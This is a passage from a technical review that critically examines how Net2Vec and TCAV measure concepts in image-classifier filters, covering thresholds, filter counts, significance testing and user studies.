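| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54, wheelchair 0.53, water wheel 0.48 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52, road 0.51, licence plate 0.49 |

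These are far above the roughly 0.06 typical of random directions in this space. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that segmentation groups objects of a similar category, such as dogs and cats, while classification groups wholes with their parts, such as dogs and muzzles.

The paper's own examples fit this poorly. Three of the five segmentation neighbours of "dog" are parts of a dog, and "muzzle" is as close as "horse". The segmentation neighbours of "wheel" are mostly things that have wheels. In classification, "house" is close to "dacha" and "hovel", which are kinds of house.

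A simpler explanation is that neighbours are concepts whose labels overlap. If two labels applied to exactly the same images, the classification tasks would be identical, and the vectors would differ only because of randomness in training. A photograph with a muzzle nearly always shows an animal, and the nearest classification neighbours of "bedroom" are "headboard" (0.90) and "bed" (0.85). In segmentation, wheels fill much of a bicycle's outline, so the models for wheels and bicycles have to mark many of the same pixels. Fong and Vedaldi observe that the classification vectors seem more sensitive to context, with sheep, cows and horses in one group and the indoor animals, cats and dogs, in another.

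On this account, the similarities partly reflect Broden's photographs, not only AlexNet. If most sheep stand on grass, a grass filter helps detect sheep, whether or not the network links the two. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) distinguishes bias in the network from bias in a concept's training images, and randomising the backgrounds can remove only the second kind. Repeating the comparison on images with random backgrounds would show how much of the geometry remains.

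It would also help to know how similar two vectors for the *same* concept are. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* reports that linear methods give different vectors when run several times on one concept, and averages several runs to reduce the problem. If two runs for "dog" had a cosine of only 0.85, rather than 0.99, much of the difference between "dog" and "cat", whose cosine is 0.81, could come from variation between runs.

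Some of Broden's labels are near-duplicates, which allows a rough check on this. Fong and Vedaldi sorted the 682 segmentation vectors into 50 clusters. "Leaf" and "leaves" fell in the same cluster, as did "curtain" and "curtains". But "cloud" fell in the same cluster as "sky", while "clouds" fell in a miscellaneous cluster of more than a hundred concepts, including "bread", "rifle" and "sewing machine". Many clusters are sensible, such as one of animals and their parts, so the vectors clearly contain information about meaning, but for some concepts they seem to be mostly noise.

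### Vector arithmetic

Adding and subtracting word embeddings can complete analogies between words. Fong and Vedaldi tried the same arithmetic with segmentation vectors. The nearest concept to "grass + blue − green" was "sky", which fits the analogy that grass is to green as sky is to blue. "Grass − green" gave "earth" and "path", and "tree − wood" gave "plant" and "flower".

However, the cosine between "grass + blue − green" and "sky" is only 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees. If the concept vectors were about 680 random directions in 256 dimensions, the nearest one would typically have a cosine of about 0.2. The ranking is better evidence, because chance would seldom put "sky" first and the next concepts, "patio" and "greenhouse", are well behind at 0.10. The results for "person − torso" are weaker still. "Foot" (0.12) and "hand" (0.10) come first, but "grass" and "mountain pass" (both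 0.09) are next.

The arithmetic may contribute little even when the ranking is sensible. "Blue" and "sky" are already in the same cluster, so "sky" might come first for "blue" alone, without adding "grass" or subtracting "green". Similarly, four of the five nearest concepts to "tree − wood" (plant, brush, bush and green) are in the same cluster as "tree". A proper test would compare each result with the nearest neighbours of the original vectors, over a large set of analogies fixed in advance. Four chosen examples can't establish that the network represents a property such as colour as a component that can be subtracted from "grass".

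### Comparing networks

Two networks' concept vectors can't be compared directly, because filter 12 in one has no particular connection to filter 12 in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of filters. Fong and Vedaldi therefore compare the relations between concepts. They put a network's C concept vectors, each of length one, into the rows of a matrix W. The product WWᵀ is then a C × C table of the cosines between all pairs of concepts, and the distance between networks i and j is the sum of the squared differences between their tables:

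D = ‖WᵢWᵢᵀ − WⱼWⱼᵀ‖²

They applied this to 24 sets of vectors for 501 concepts. Eleven networks provided two sets each, one per task. The other two sets came from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories, and Word2Vec, which learns word embeddings from text (here, Wikipedia). Some of the networks were AlexNets trained without human labels. The classification vectors of two of these, one trained on tracking objects in video and the other on sound, were unlike most of the other sets.

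The classification vectors were closer than the segmentation vectors to both WordNet and Word2Vec. The Word2Vec result makes sense if classification reflects which things appear together, since Word2Vec learns from which words appear together. But if segmentation were the task that groups concepts by category, its vectors should have been closer to WordNet. This is further evidence against that reading, though not strong, because D also depends on the general level of the cosines. Two networks that rank all pairs of concepts identically will still be far apart if one has higher cosines throughout.

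A more basic limitation of D is that it can't show whether a network codes a concept in a single unit or a combination, because rotating all of a network's concept vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged. Suppose one network has the vectors (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cat", and another has (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The cosine between dog and cat is 0.8 in both, so the distance between the networks is zero, even though the vector for "dog" uses one filter in the first network and two in the second.

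## How many filters does a concept need, by Net2Vec's measure?

Four years before Net2Vec, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik looked for "grandmother cells" in a network with AlexNet's architecture (*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, 2014). Neuroscientists use this name for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother's face. In a network, a grandmother cell for cats would be a filter that responds strongly to every cat and to nothing else.

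They used the 256 filters of the last convolutional layer and the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, an image collection with a hand-drawn box around each object. For each box they took every filter's highest activation. They then measured how well a single filter's activations separated a class from the other 19, using average precision, which takes every possible threshold into account and is high only if the filter detects most of the class and little else. Bicycles, people, cars and cats each had a filter that did well. For most other classes, a threshold low enough to detect even a modest share of the right objects also let in many wrong ones.

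To count the filters a class needs, Agrawal and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters. They then retrained it on only the filters with the largest weights, as Net2Vec later did. The table gives the number of filters that reached 50% and 90% of the full classifier's average precision, for half of the classes.

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
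| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Chair | 5 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The number of filters a concept needs depends heavily on how good the detector has to be. Across all 20 classes, the median is 10 filters for half of the full performance and 40 for 90% of it. Further training on the 20 classes slightly reduced the number needed for most of them, and the number for cows at the 90% level fell from 100 to 50.

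Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most important filters for each class and found little overlap except between related classes. They took this as further evidence of a distributed code, but it seems to be evidence against one, because in a distributed code each filter helps represent many things, so classes should share filters. Some sharing is unavoidable here, because the 20 lists of 50 have 1,000 places and there are only 256 filters, so each filter appears on nearly four lists on average.

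### From 20 classes to 1,189 concepts

Fong and Vedaldi extended the comparison to all of Broden's usable concepts. On held-out images, learned combinations did better on average than single filters in both segmentation and classification. The combinations scored two to four times as high as single filters in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in self-supervised networks, which learned from tasks such as tracking objects in video. Fong and Vedaldi report gains of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy for individual concepts.

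They suggest that self-supervised networks code Broden's concepts in a more distributed way. This may be right, since these networks weren't trained to tell dogs from cats. But a ratio can also be large just because the single filter's score is close to zero. If a combination can reach an IoU of 0.05 in any network by marking most of the image, it will look five times as good as a filter that scores 0.01 but only twice as good as one that scores 0.025.

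In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of filters at which performance levelled off depended on the category and the task. In segmentation, it was about 8 for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, performance on scenes was close to its best with about 15 filters, and performance on most categories had levelled off by 50, which agrees well with the median of 40 in the earlier study. However, both studies rank filters by weight, so the true minimum may be lower.

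The PASCAL classes appear in both studies, and the number of filters they need depends on the task. Cows needed 100 filters to reach 90% of full performance in the 2014 study, but in Net2Vec's segmentation task their score peaked with a small number of filters and then declined slightly. As filters were added, the score for television monitors fell a great deal, while the scores for aeroplanes and sofas kept improving. The scores for bottles and chairs were low throughout and were highest with a single filter, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to overfitting and to differences between the collections that supplied the images.

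If a curve falls as filters are added, training found worse weights when it had more of them to set. The extra filters can't have removed information, because training could have set their weights to zero. The point where a curve peaks or levels off therefore depends on the number of training images and the choice of optimiser, as well as on how the network codes the concept.

### Why does the combination ever lose?

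The same reasoning applies to the paper's main comparison. A single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so the best possible combination can't do worse than the best filter on the training images, apart from differences in how the two masks are enlarged. It can lose only because training missed the best weights or because the weights it found don't carry over to new images. Fong and Vedaldi report how often the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter on held-out images, for each of AlexNet's convolutional layers:

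| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Net2Vec reports that a combination of filters fails to match the best single filter for around 10% of concepts. That is about right for classification, but for segmentation the failure rate rises to 24.3% in the last layer, about 166 of the 682 concepts.

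Most of these failures can be explained by too few training images or by small objects. Fong and Vedaldi count 133 concepts that failed at classification in the last layer. Of these, 103 appeared in at most 20 training images, and all but one appeared in fewer than 100. A model with 256 weights and a bias can easily overfit so few examples. The segmentation failures were mostly concepts with 10 to 100 training images, or objects that covered less than 1% of the image on average. The last layer has 169 positions, so such an object covers less than two of them.

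These failures are therefore poor evidence that some concepts have a filter of their own. The successes are also weaker evidence than they look, partly because the percentages include ties. Many concepts had very few validation images, and with only four or six to classify, two quite different models will often get the same number right. Fong and Vedaldi note that having so few images also allows a single filter to reach 100% accuracy, and one filter scored 0% on indoor badminton courts.

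Even when a combination clearly outperforms the best single filter, that doesn't show that the concept *requires* several filters. Suppose three filters each detect 80% of dogs and miss dogs independently of one another. At least one will respond to about 99% of dogs, so combining them helps even though each is already a fairly good dog detector. Similarly, filters 109, 130 and 176 in AlexNet's last layer have IoUs of 0.19, 0.15 and 0.19 for dogs. They could be a distributed code or several partial copies of one detector, depending on whether they respond to different kinds of dog or different parts of a dog, which the IoU scores don't measure.

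A filter's weight correlated significantly with its own IoU for 82% of concepts in the last layer, but for only 47% in the first. In the deeper layers, the learned weights are therefore often larger for filters that partly detect the concept by themselves. This fits the view that many filters are imperfect detectors better than the view that each filter is meaningless alone. Negative weights complicate this interpretation because they may only cancel noise.

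### Do concepts share filters?

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each filter was best for. In the first layer, around 15% of filters were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. In every layer, some filters were best for several concepts, and many were not the best for any concept in at least one of the tasks.

Much of this is unavoidable because there are far more concepts than filters. The first layer has 64 filters, so the 682 segmentation concepts average 10.7 per filter however the network works. In the last layer the average is 2.7. The best filter for a concept may also segment it poorly. Filter 1 in the last layer was the best choice for 22 concepts, but its IoU ranged from 0.17 for "videos" and 0.14 for "bookcase" to 0.008 for "clock" and zero for "shops", so it makes little sense to say that this filter codes clocks.

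The lists in the supplement also show that a simple feature can be the best match for several concepts. One first-layer filter was the best choice for red (IoU 0.098), bird feeders (0.219), circus tents (0.110) and tail lights (0.053). First-layer filters detect little more than edges and colours, so this one presumably responded to red, and the bird feeders in the validation images happened to be red.

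By a stricter test, thirteen filters in the last layer had an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept on both the training and validation images. Filter 66 scored 0.21 for sheep, 0.21 for horses and 0.20 for cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. Filter 55 scored 0.21 for tunnels and 0.18 for washing machines. Filter 248 scored 0.28 for labyrinths, 0.18 for bicycles and 0.15 for steering wheels.

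These filters clearly aren't exclusive to one Broden concept. But Fong and Vedaldi note that filter 248 may be responding to a single circular or swirly pattern that Broden has no label for. If so, the filter has one consistent meaning and seems to be shared between concepts only because of Broden's choice of labels. The thirteen filters are also only 5% of the layer. The claim that filters *often* help code several concepts therefore rests more on the learned weights, which spread over many filters, than on filters that detect several concepts well by themselves.

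### The threshold holds single filters back

A more serious problem for the segmentation results is the 0.5% threshold that Net2Vec takes from Network Dissection. If a concept covers a share q of all the pixels in the collection, and q is more than 0.5%, a single filter's IoU can't exceed 0.005/q, apart from changes in the mask's area when it is enlarged. Scoring only the images that contain the concept doesn't raise this limit, because the filter's mask can't cover more pixels in those images than it does in the whole collection.

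If Broden's eleven colours together cover every pixel, the average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or about 9%. Its limit is then 0.055, even for a filter that tracks the colour perfectly.

Combinations can exceed this limit because each filter can cover a different 0.5% of the pixels. Covering 9% takes at least 19 filters, and more if their masks overlap. This could explain why colours took 128 filters to level off and objects took 16, even if the network codes both in the same way.

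A combination that carries no information about an average colour can score higher than a filter that tracks it perfectly. If all 256 filters have the same positive weight, the mask includes every position where at least one of them fires. If the filters fire independently, the mask covers 1 − 0.995²⁵⁶, or about 72%, of positions. A random mask of this size has an IoU of about 0.088 with a concept that covers 1/11 of the pixels, compared with 0.055 for the perfect filter. Given the threshold, Fong and Vedaldi's result for colours, where combinations did up to four times as well as single filters, is almost no evidence for their claim that even simple concepts benefit from several filters.

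The argument is much weaker for objects. Broden has 584 of them, so if each pixel has at most one object label, the average object covers less than 0.2% of the pixels. The filter's 0.5% is more than enough to cover that, so the formula sets no limit below 1. The limit would fall below 1 only for very common and large objects, such as sky, walls and perhaps people.

The threshold can still put a filter for a smaller object at a disadvantage. Each filter exceeds its threshold at an average of only 0.85 of the 169 positions in an image. A filter that exceeds it at eight positions whenever it responds can therefore respond in only about one image in ten. If some of those images show cats or sheep instead of dogs, fewer can show dogs, and dogs that activate the filter only moderately will fall below the threshold.

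Fong and Vedaldi also found that, for dogs and trains, the best single filter had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because no activation passed the threshold. They say that the overall IoU ignores such images, but under their formula each one adds the concept's area to the union and lowers the score. When they left these images out and sampled the rest from the lowest-scoring to the highest, the filter combinations gave sensible masks for dogs and aeroplanes even near the bottom of the range, while the single filters did so only near the top.

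Some of the missed images may have had useful activations just below the threshold. But when Fong and Vedaldi ranked all images by the highest activation of the best filter for trains, the first image with a train came 27th. A lower threshold would find more trains, but any threshold that included a train would also include the 26 images without trains that ranked above the first train.

The threshold, by contrast, doesn't seem to hurt combinations. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, trained Net2Vec models with and without it and found no effect on their test scores. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier tried a much lower threshold, replacing each activation in the last convolutional layer with 1 if it was positive and 0 if it wasn't. Mean average precision for classifying PASCAL images fell only from 65.6% to 60.8%. With 256 filters,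 the pattern of which ones are active makes up for most of the lost detail, but a single filter has no such pattern.

A fairer test would choose the best threshold for each pair of filter and concept before comparing the filter with a combination. Net2Vec's segmentation experiments don't include this test. The share of the gain that comes from the threshold is therefore unknown for objects, though it is probably large for colours.

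### Classification avoids the problem

Net2Vec's classification task doesn't use the threshold, and learning a bias for a single filter amounts to choosing the best cut-off for that filter and concept. Combinations still did clearly better than single filters on average, so the threshold can't fully explain their advantage.

However, this comparison has a different weakness. Net2Vec keeps the single filter with the largest weight, which needn't be the best one. One filter in the last layer had the largest weight for more than a hundred concepts, including ski resorts, supermarkets, lighthouses, eyebrows and elephants. Its accuracy on elephants was 50%, no better than guessing. At least one of the other 255 filters could probably have done better.

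The 2014 results avoid both weaknesses. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, and Agrawal and colleagues computed it for every filter instead of using the weights to pick one. They found that single filters are poor detectors for most classes. This is therefore the best support for the claim that most concepts need several filters, although it covers only 20 classes and one network design. It also allows for exceptions, since a single filter gave half of the full performance for people.

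### Later comparisons

Most later work on Net2Vec adapts it to new uses. *Concept Embedding Analysis* reviews extensions including models that predict the centre of an object part instead of its outline, and models for large object detectors. Some of this later work also affects how far we can trust the original numbers.

Schwalbe tested Net2Vec on body parts (legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes), because someone checking the safety of a pedestrian detector might need to know whether the network recognises them. The original method's average IoU for parts was below 0.05, which a model can match by marking the entire image. If an arm covers 4% of an image, a mask of the whole image has an IoU of 0.04. The scores rose considerably with a loss that directly measures overlap, a different optimiser, a smaller batch size and a higher learning rate.

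The layer therefore contained the information about body parts, but the original training did not extract it. This undermines the result that performance on parts levels off at about eight filters. Fong and Vedaldi themselves suspected that training became less stable as they added filters for parts and materials. With better training, performance on parts might have kept improving beyond eight filters.

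*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* directly replicates the comparison between a single filter, 16 filters and all filters on six newer networks, using images of everyday scenes from the MS COCO dataset. Three of the networks are convolutional and three use transformers, with their activations rearranged into maps. Using all filters worked best and using a single filter worked worst, so the ranking isn't peculiar to AlexNet.

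The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. To treat all methods alike, the study passed the single filter's activations through a sigmoid and thresholded the result at ½, which marks every position where the activation is above zero. In the network that Agrawal and colleagues used, about 28% of the last convolutional layer's activations were positive. If that is typical, a single filter's mask will be far too large for most objects, whereas Network Dissection's mask is often too small. Neither rule sets the filter's threshold to suit the concept.

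The 16-filter version might also have come closer to the full combination if its weights had been retrained. The study describes it as Net2Vec with all but the 16 largest weights set to zero, and doesn't mention retraining those 16. Weights learned alongside hundreds of others can work badly without them.

The same study raises a more basic doubt about counting filters, because a concept may not have a single code. The study fits a separate vector to each image and then groups similar vectors. In the two object detectors, the vectors for cars fell into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. If near cars use filters A and B and distant cars use C and D, a single vector for "car" needs four filters, even though each car needs only two. Averaging the vectors within each group gave segmentations about as good as Net2Vec's or slightly better.

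It is unclear how common such groups are. Schwalbe found that one vector per body part worked about equally well for people at different distances, once she allowed for the way IoU penalises errors on small objects. But she used different networks and concepts.

Some of the filters in a combination may respond to the concept's usual background rather than to the concept. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested Net2Vec vectors from seven networks on objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto random scenes. IoU was higher on the original backgrounds than on the random ones, by 21% for birds, 18% for sheep and 15% for cows. Scores for dogs and giant pandas hardly changed, so the pasting itself, which can leave unnatural edges, probably doesn't explain the differences.

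When the researchers trained new vectors on images with random backgrounds, these differed substantially from the original vectors and segmented better across backgrounds. At least some of the bias therefore came from the photographs used to define the concept. For birds or sheep, a combination may beat a single filter partly by adding filters for sky or grass, which would raise both its score and the number of filters it seems to need. The researchers didn't test single filters in the same way, so their results don't show how much of the single filters' disadvantage would remain on random backgrounds.

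## How does TCAV find a direction and measure sensitivity along it?

Net2Vec's scores measure how well a weighted sum of filters can detect a concept, but not whether the network's own answer depends on that concept. TCAV measures that dependence. For a class such as "zebra" and a concept such as "striped", the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step towards "striped" in activation space raises the network's output for "zebra".

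Kim and colleagues developed TCAV as an alternative to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a single prediction. A saliency map might highlight a customer's glasses in a photograph of a cash machine, but it can't show whether glasses matter for cash machines in general. TCAV gives one number for a whole class, and the user can choose the concept after the network is trained.

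### From example images to a CAV

The user first collects images that show the concept. The concept doesn't need to be outlined in them, and they don't have to come from the network's training data. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues found 30 pictures per concept with an image search engine. *TCAV for image classification for googlenet model*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, uses 120 striped textures from Broden. The user also needs images for contrast, usually a random sample from a large collection such as ImageNet.

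The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and TCAV flattens each image's activations there into one list. In one of the tutorial's GoogLeNet layers, 14 × 14 positions and 512 units give 100,352 numbers per image. A linear classifier then treats each list as a point and learns to separate the two sets. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report that the original software uses a linear support vector machine by default, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. Logistic regression is a common alternative, and some later versions instead subtract the average of the random points from the average of the concept points.

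The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the side with the concept images. The classifier's score for "striped" therefore rises fastest in that direction.

Flattening gives each unit a separate weight at each of the 196 positions, whereas Net2Vec gives each unit one weight for all positions. If the stripes in the examples are mostly near the centre, the CAV may put most of its weight there. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) confirms that CAVs can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

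With 100,352 coordinates and 240 images, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups, even random ones, so the classifier's accuracy is meaningful only on images it hasn't trained on. Kim and colleagues measured it on a held-out set a third the size of the training set.

### Conceptual sensitivity

The next step is to measure how the class output changes along the CAV. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns these activations into the class's *logit*. This is the raw score for the class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. If v is the CAV, the image's conceptual sensitivity is the directional derivative

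S(x) = lim(ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h(f(x)) gives the rate at which the logit changes with each activation in the layer. The dot product multiplies each rate by the CAV's weight for that activation and adds up the results. TCAV therefore takes the derivative of the logit along a concept's direction, whereas many saliency maps take it with respect to each pixel.

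Suppose a layer has three activations, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the user tests four zebra images:

| Image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Gradient · CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1, 5) | 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 5) | 0.6 − 0.8 + 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, −3) | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−1, 2, 0) | −0.6 + 1.6 + 0 | 1.0 |

In the first three images, the third activation has the largest effect on the zebra logit, but it doesn't affect the sensitivity because its weight in the CAV is zero.

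### The TCAV score

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. Here three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. The sizes of the sensitivities don't affect the score. If the second image's sensitivity were −20 instead of −0.2, the score would still be 0.75, although the average sensitivity would be about −4.5.

Captum therefore reports the average as well. In one GoogLeNet layer, "striped" had a score of 1.00 for zebras with each of two random sets, but the average sensitivity was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other. Some of this difference may come from the lengths of the two CAVs, since doubling a CAV's length doubles the average. Counting signs removes the effect of length, but a tiny change in the CAV can switch an image's contribution from 0 to 1, and *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that this can give the score a large variance.

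GoogLeNet's last block of convolutions is followed only by an average over positions and a weighted sum. Both are linear, so the gradient of the zebra logit is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity. Any single CAV in that layer therefore has a score of exactly 0 or 1, and a score of 1 doesn't mean that many zebras independently gave the same result. Intermediate scores can appear only when the user averages over several CAVs.

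The official TCAV code departs from the published definition by differentiating the cross-entropy loss instead of the logit, according to PyTorch Concepts' documentation page *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*. This loss is minus the logarithm of the class's predicted probability, so it also depends on the other classes. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "zebra" and 0.4 for "tiger", and a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 0.4 and the tiger logit at 0.9. The logarithm of the zebra probability then changes at a rate of 0.4 − (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) = −0.2, so the image counts towards the zebra score when the code uses the logit but not when it uses the loss.

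The logit version tests whether stripes raise the evidence for "zebra", while the loss version tests whether they make "zebra" more probable compared with the alternatives, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. The loss version may be more useful for a class with close alternatives.

### Testing the score against chance

A linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of images, and every vector has a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept images but a new random set each time, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The test is two-sided because a score well below 0.5 is also informative, since it means that a step towards the concept usually lowers the class output.

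In one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, which would have been hard to explain, but its CAV failed the test. In the layers where CAVs passed the test, "striped" always had the highest score of the textures.

Kim's conference slides describe a slightly different test, which compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images instead of concept images. The two tests should usually agree. If both sets of images are random samples of the same size, swapping them reverses the CAV and turns a score of s into 1 − s, provided no derivative is exactly zero. The average over many random pairs must then be 0.5, though the average over only a few can differ noticeably. Captum instead compares the scores for "striped" with the scores for the random images from the same classifiers. Each pair of scores adds up to 1, so this also tests whether the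 average for "striped" differs from 0.5.

A concept can pass the test without being important, because the test only checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5 and easily passes. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs per concept, which would raise the standard error to 0.018, and the same average would fail. The significance of a weak effect therefore depends partly on how many CAVs the user trains.

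The repeated runs also share the same concept images, so the test can't detect a problem with those images. LIT's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide to Google's tool for inspecting models, gives the example of "striped" images that all happen to show T-shirts. The CAV would partly represent T-shirts even if the test used five hundred different random sets.

### Relative CAVs

One remedy for the T-shirt problem is to replace the random images with T-shirts that have no stripes. Both groups then contain T-shirts, so the classifier has to rely on the stripes. Kim and colleagues call the resulting direction a relative CAV. The same method can compare similar concepts directly, for example striped textures against dotted and zigzagged ones.

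A relative score only compares a concept with the alternatives, so it can be high even for a concept that makes the class less likely. Suppose a step towards "striped" lowers a class's logit by 0.1 and a step towards "dotted" lowers it by 0.5. If the relative CAV is roughly the difference between these two directions, a step along it raises the logit by about 0.4, which would give "striped" a high relative score. With two concepts, the relative scores also add up to 1 (again apart from derivatives of zero), so they can't show that both concepts matter or that neither does.

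Kim and colleagues' main results for image classifiers are relative scores. For example, when they report that red is important for fire engines, they mean red as opposed to the other colours they tested.

### Results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3

They calculated these scores for all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3, a later network. Many results were unsurprising: "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts. This gave quantitative confirmation of an earlier finding, in which researchers generated a picture of what a network responds to as a dumbbell and it included an arm holding the weight.

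Other results suggested that the networks had picked up social biases without any labels for gender or race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". One of four racial groups was strongly associated with "ping-pong ball", which again agreed with an earlier finding.

The unsurprising results show that TCAV gives sensible scores where people already know roughly what to expect. They don't show how accurate the scores are, because nobody had an independent measure of how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes. The bias results are harder to interpret because the pictures for "female" may also have differed from the comparison pictures in clothing or background. The CAV would then include those differences, and the high score for "apron" might have little to do with gender itself. The bias results are still a good reason to investigate the network further, for example by changing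 only the apparent gender of the person in a photograph.

The scores also varied by layer. "Striped" influenced the zebra class in earlier layers, while the signal for race grew stronger towards the output. This fits the usual view that networks detect textures early and people late. Some of the growth might come from the lack of variation between images in the last layers, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

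Kim and colleagues used the accuracy of the linear classifiers to estimate where in the network each concept becomes available. Accuracy for colours was high in every layer, while accuracy for people and objects rose in the higher layers. They rightly describe this as a lower bound, because a better classifier might find a concept in a layer where the linear one fails. But, as with any linear probe, high accuracy doesn't show that the network learned the concept or uses it. A linear classifier could probably tell red pictures from green ones using only the raw pixels.

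To check that a CAV matched its intended concept, they also sorted photographs by their similarity to the CAV, such as pictures of doctors by their similarity to "lab coat", and generated images that moved a layer's activations as far as possible along the CAV. Both checks can reveal an obvious mistake, such as a "striped" CAV that mostly ranks T-shirts highly. But they are weak evidence that the CAV is right, because the top images for Szegedy's random directions also seemed to belong together.

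A small experiment in the appendix applied TCAV to adversarial images, which are made to fool the network. One set consisted of random noise and the other of ordinary photographs with imperceptible changes. The network classified both as zebras with at least 99% confidence, but the pattern of TCAV scores differed from that of real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual scores could help detect adversarial images, but they tried only one simple attack. An attacker who knew about this check could try to imitate the normal scores.

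### Captions as a test of accuracy

To test the scores themselves, Kim and colleagues needed networks for which they knew, at least approximately, what the classifications depended on. They collected images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each picture. With no noise, the caption always named the right class, so a network could classify the images from the caption alone. With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise between 0 and 100%.

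They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the rest of the image, and if it fell, the network had probably depended on the caption. For TCAV, they trained one CAV on each class's images and another on captions, shuffling the remaining pixels to remove any other clue.

For cabs, the accuracy test showed that all four networks relied mainly on the image, even when the caption was always right. The TCAV results were consistent with this, since the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in every network. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the image. The TCAV score for the image concept rose with the noise level, as did accuracy without captions.

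This is better evidence than the zebra and fire engine results, because the accuracy test doesn't depend on TCAV or on anyone's expectations. However, it covers only four networks and two fairly distinct concepts. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify from the image alone, but it may still use the caption when there is one. The image concept is also almost the same as the class. In a network that recognises cabs by their appearance, moving along a vector that separates cabs from other pictures should nearly always raise the output for "cab". The experiment therefore doesn't show how well TCAV would measure a concept that contributes only modestly to a class, as stripes might to "tiger".

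### Can people get the same information from saliency maps?

Kim and colleagues tested saliency maps on 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using two of the same networks, those with 0% and 100% noise, and two kinds of saliency map. Each person did six tasks with a single network, one for each combination of class and map. In each task, the person saw four images with their saliency maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were.

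The maps led people to the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between the concepts or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right concept, the other kind didn't.

This is strong evidence that these maps were a poor way to compare an image with its caption. It's less clear that TCAV is better in practice, because none of the participants used it. Kim and colleagues compared people's reading of a map with a TCAV score that the researchers had calculated for the two concepts in question. Someone using TCAV in practice would first have to work out which concepts to compare.

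Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, later made the fairer comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on misleading signals, such as a hospital's tag added only to hand X-rays from the pre-puberty group, one of five age groups. They counted a network as relying on a signal only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class. This test measures a network's use of a signal more directly than accuracy without captions does, because it changes the signal and records the effect.

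TCAV detected the tag and a pattern of vertical stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave no false positives on normal networks. It had trouble detecting a third signal, a blurred background, even when they tested for it directly. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the flawed network's scores were statistically indistinguishable from a normal network's.

They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a misleading signal. The median ratings of these flawed classifiers were:

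| Explanation | Told about possible misleading signals | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 2 | 3 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

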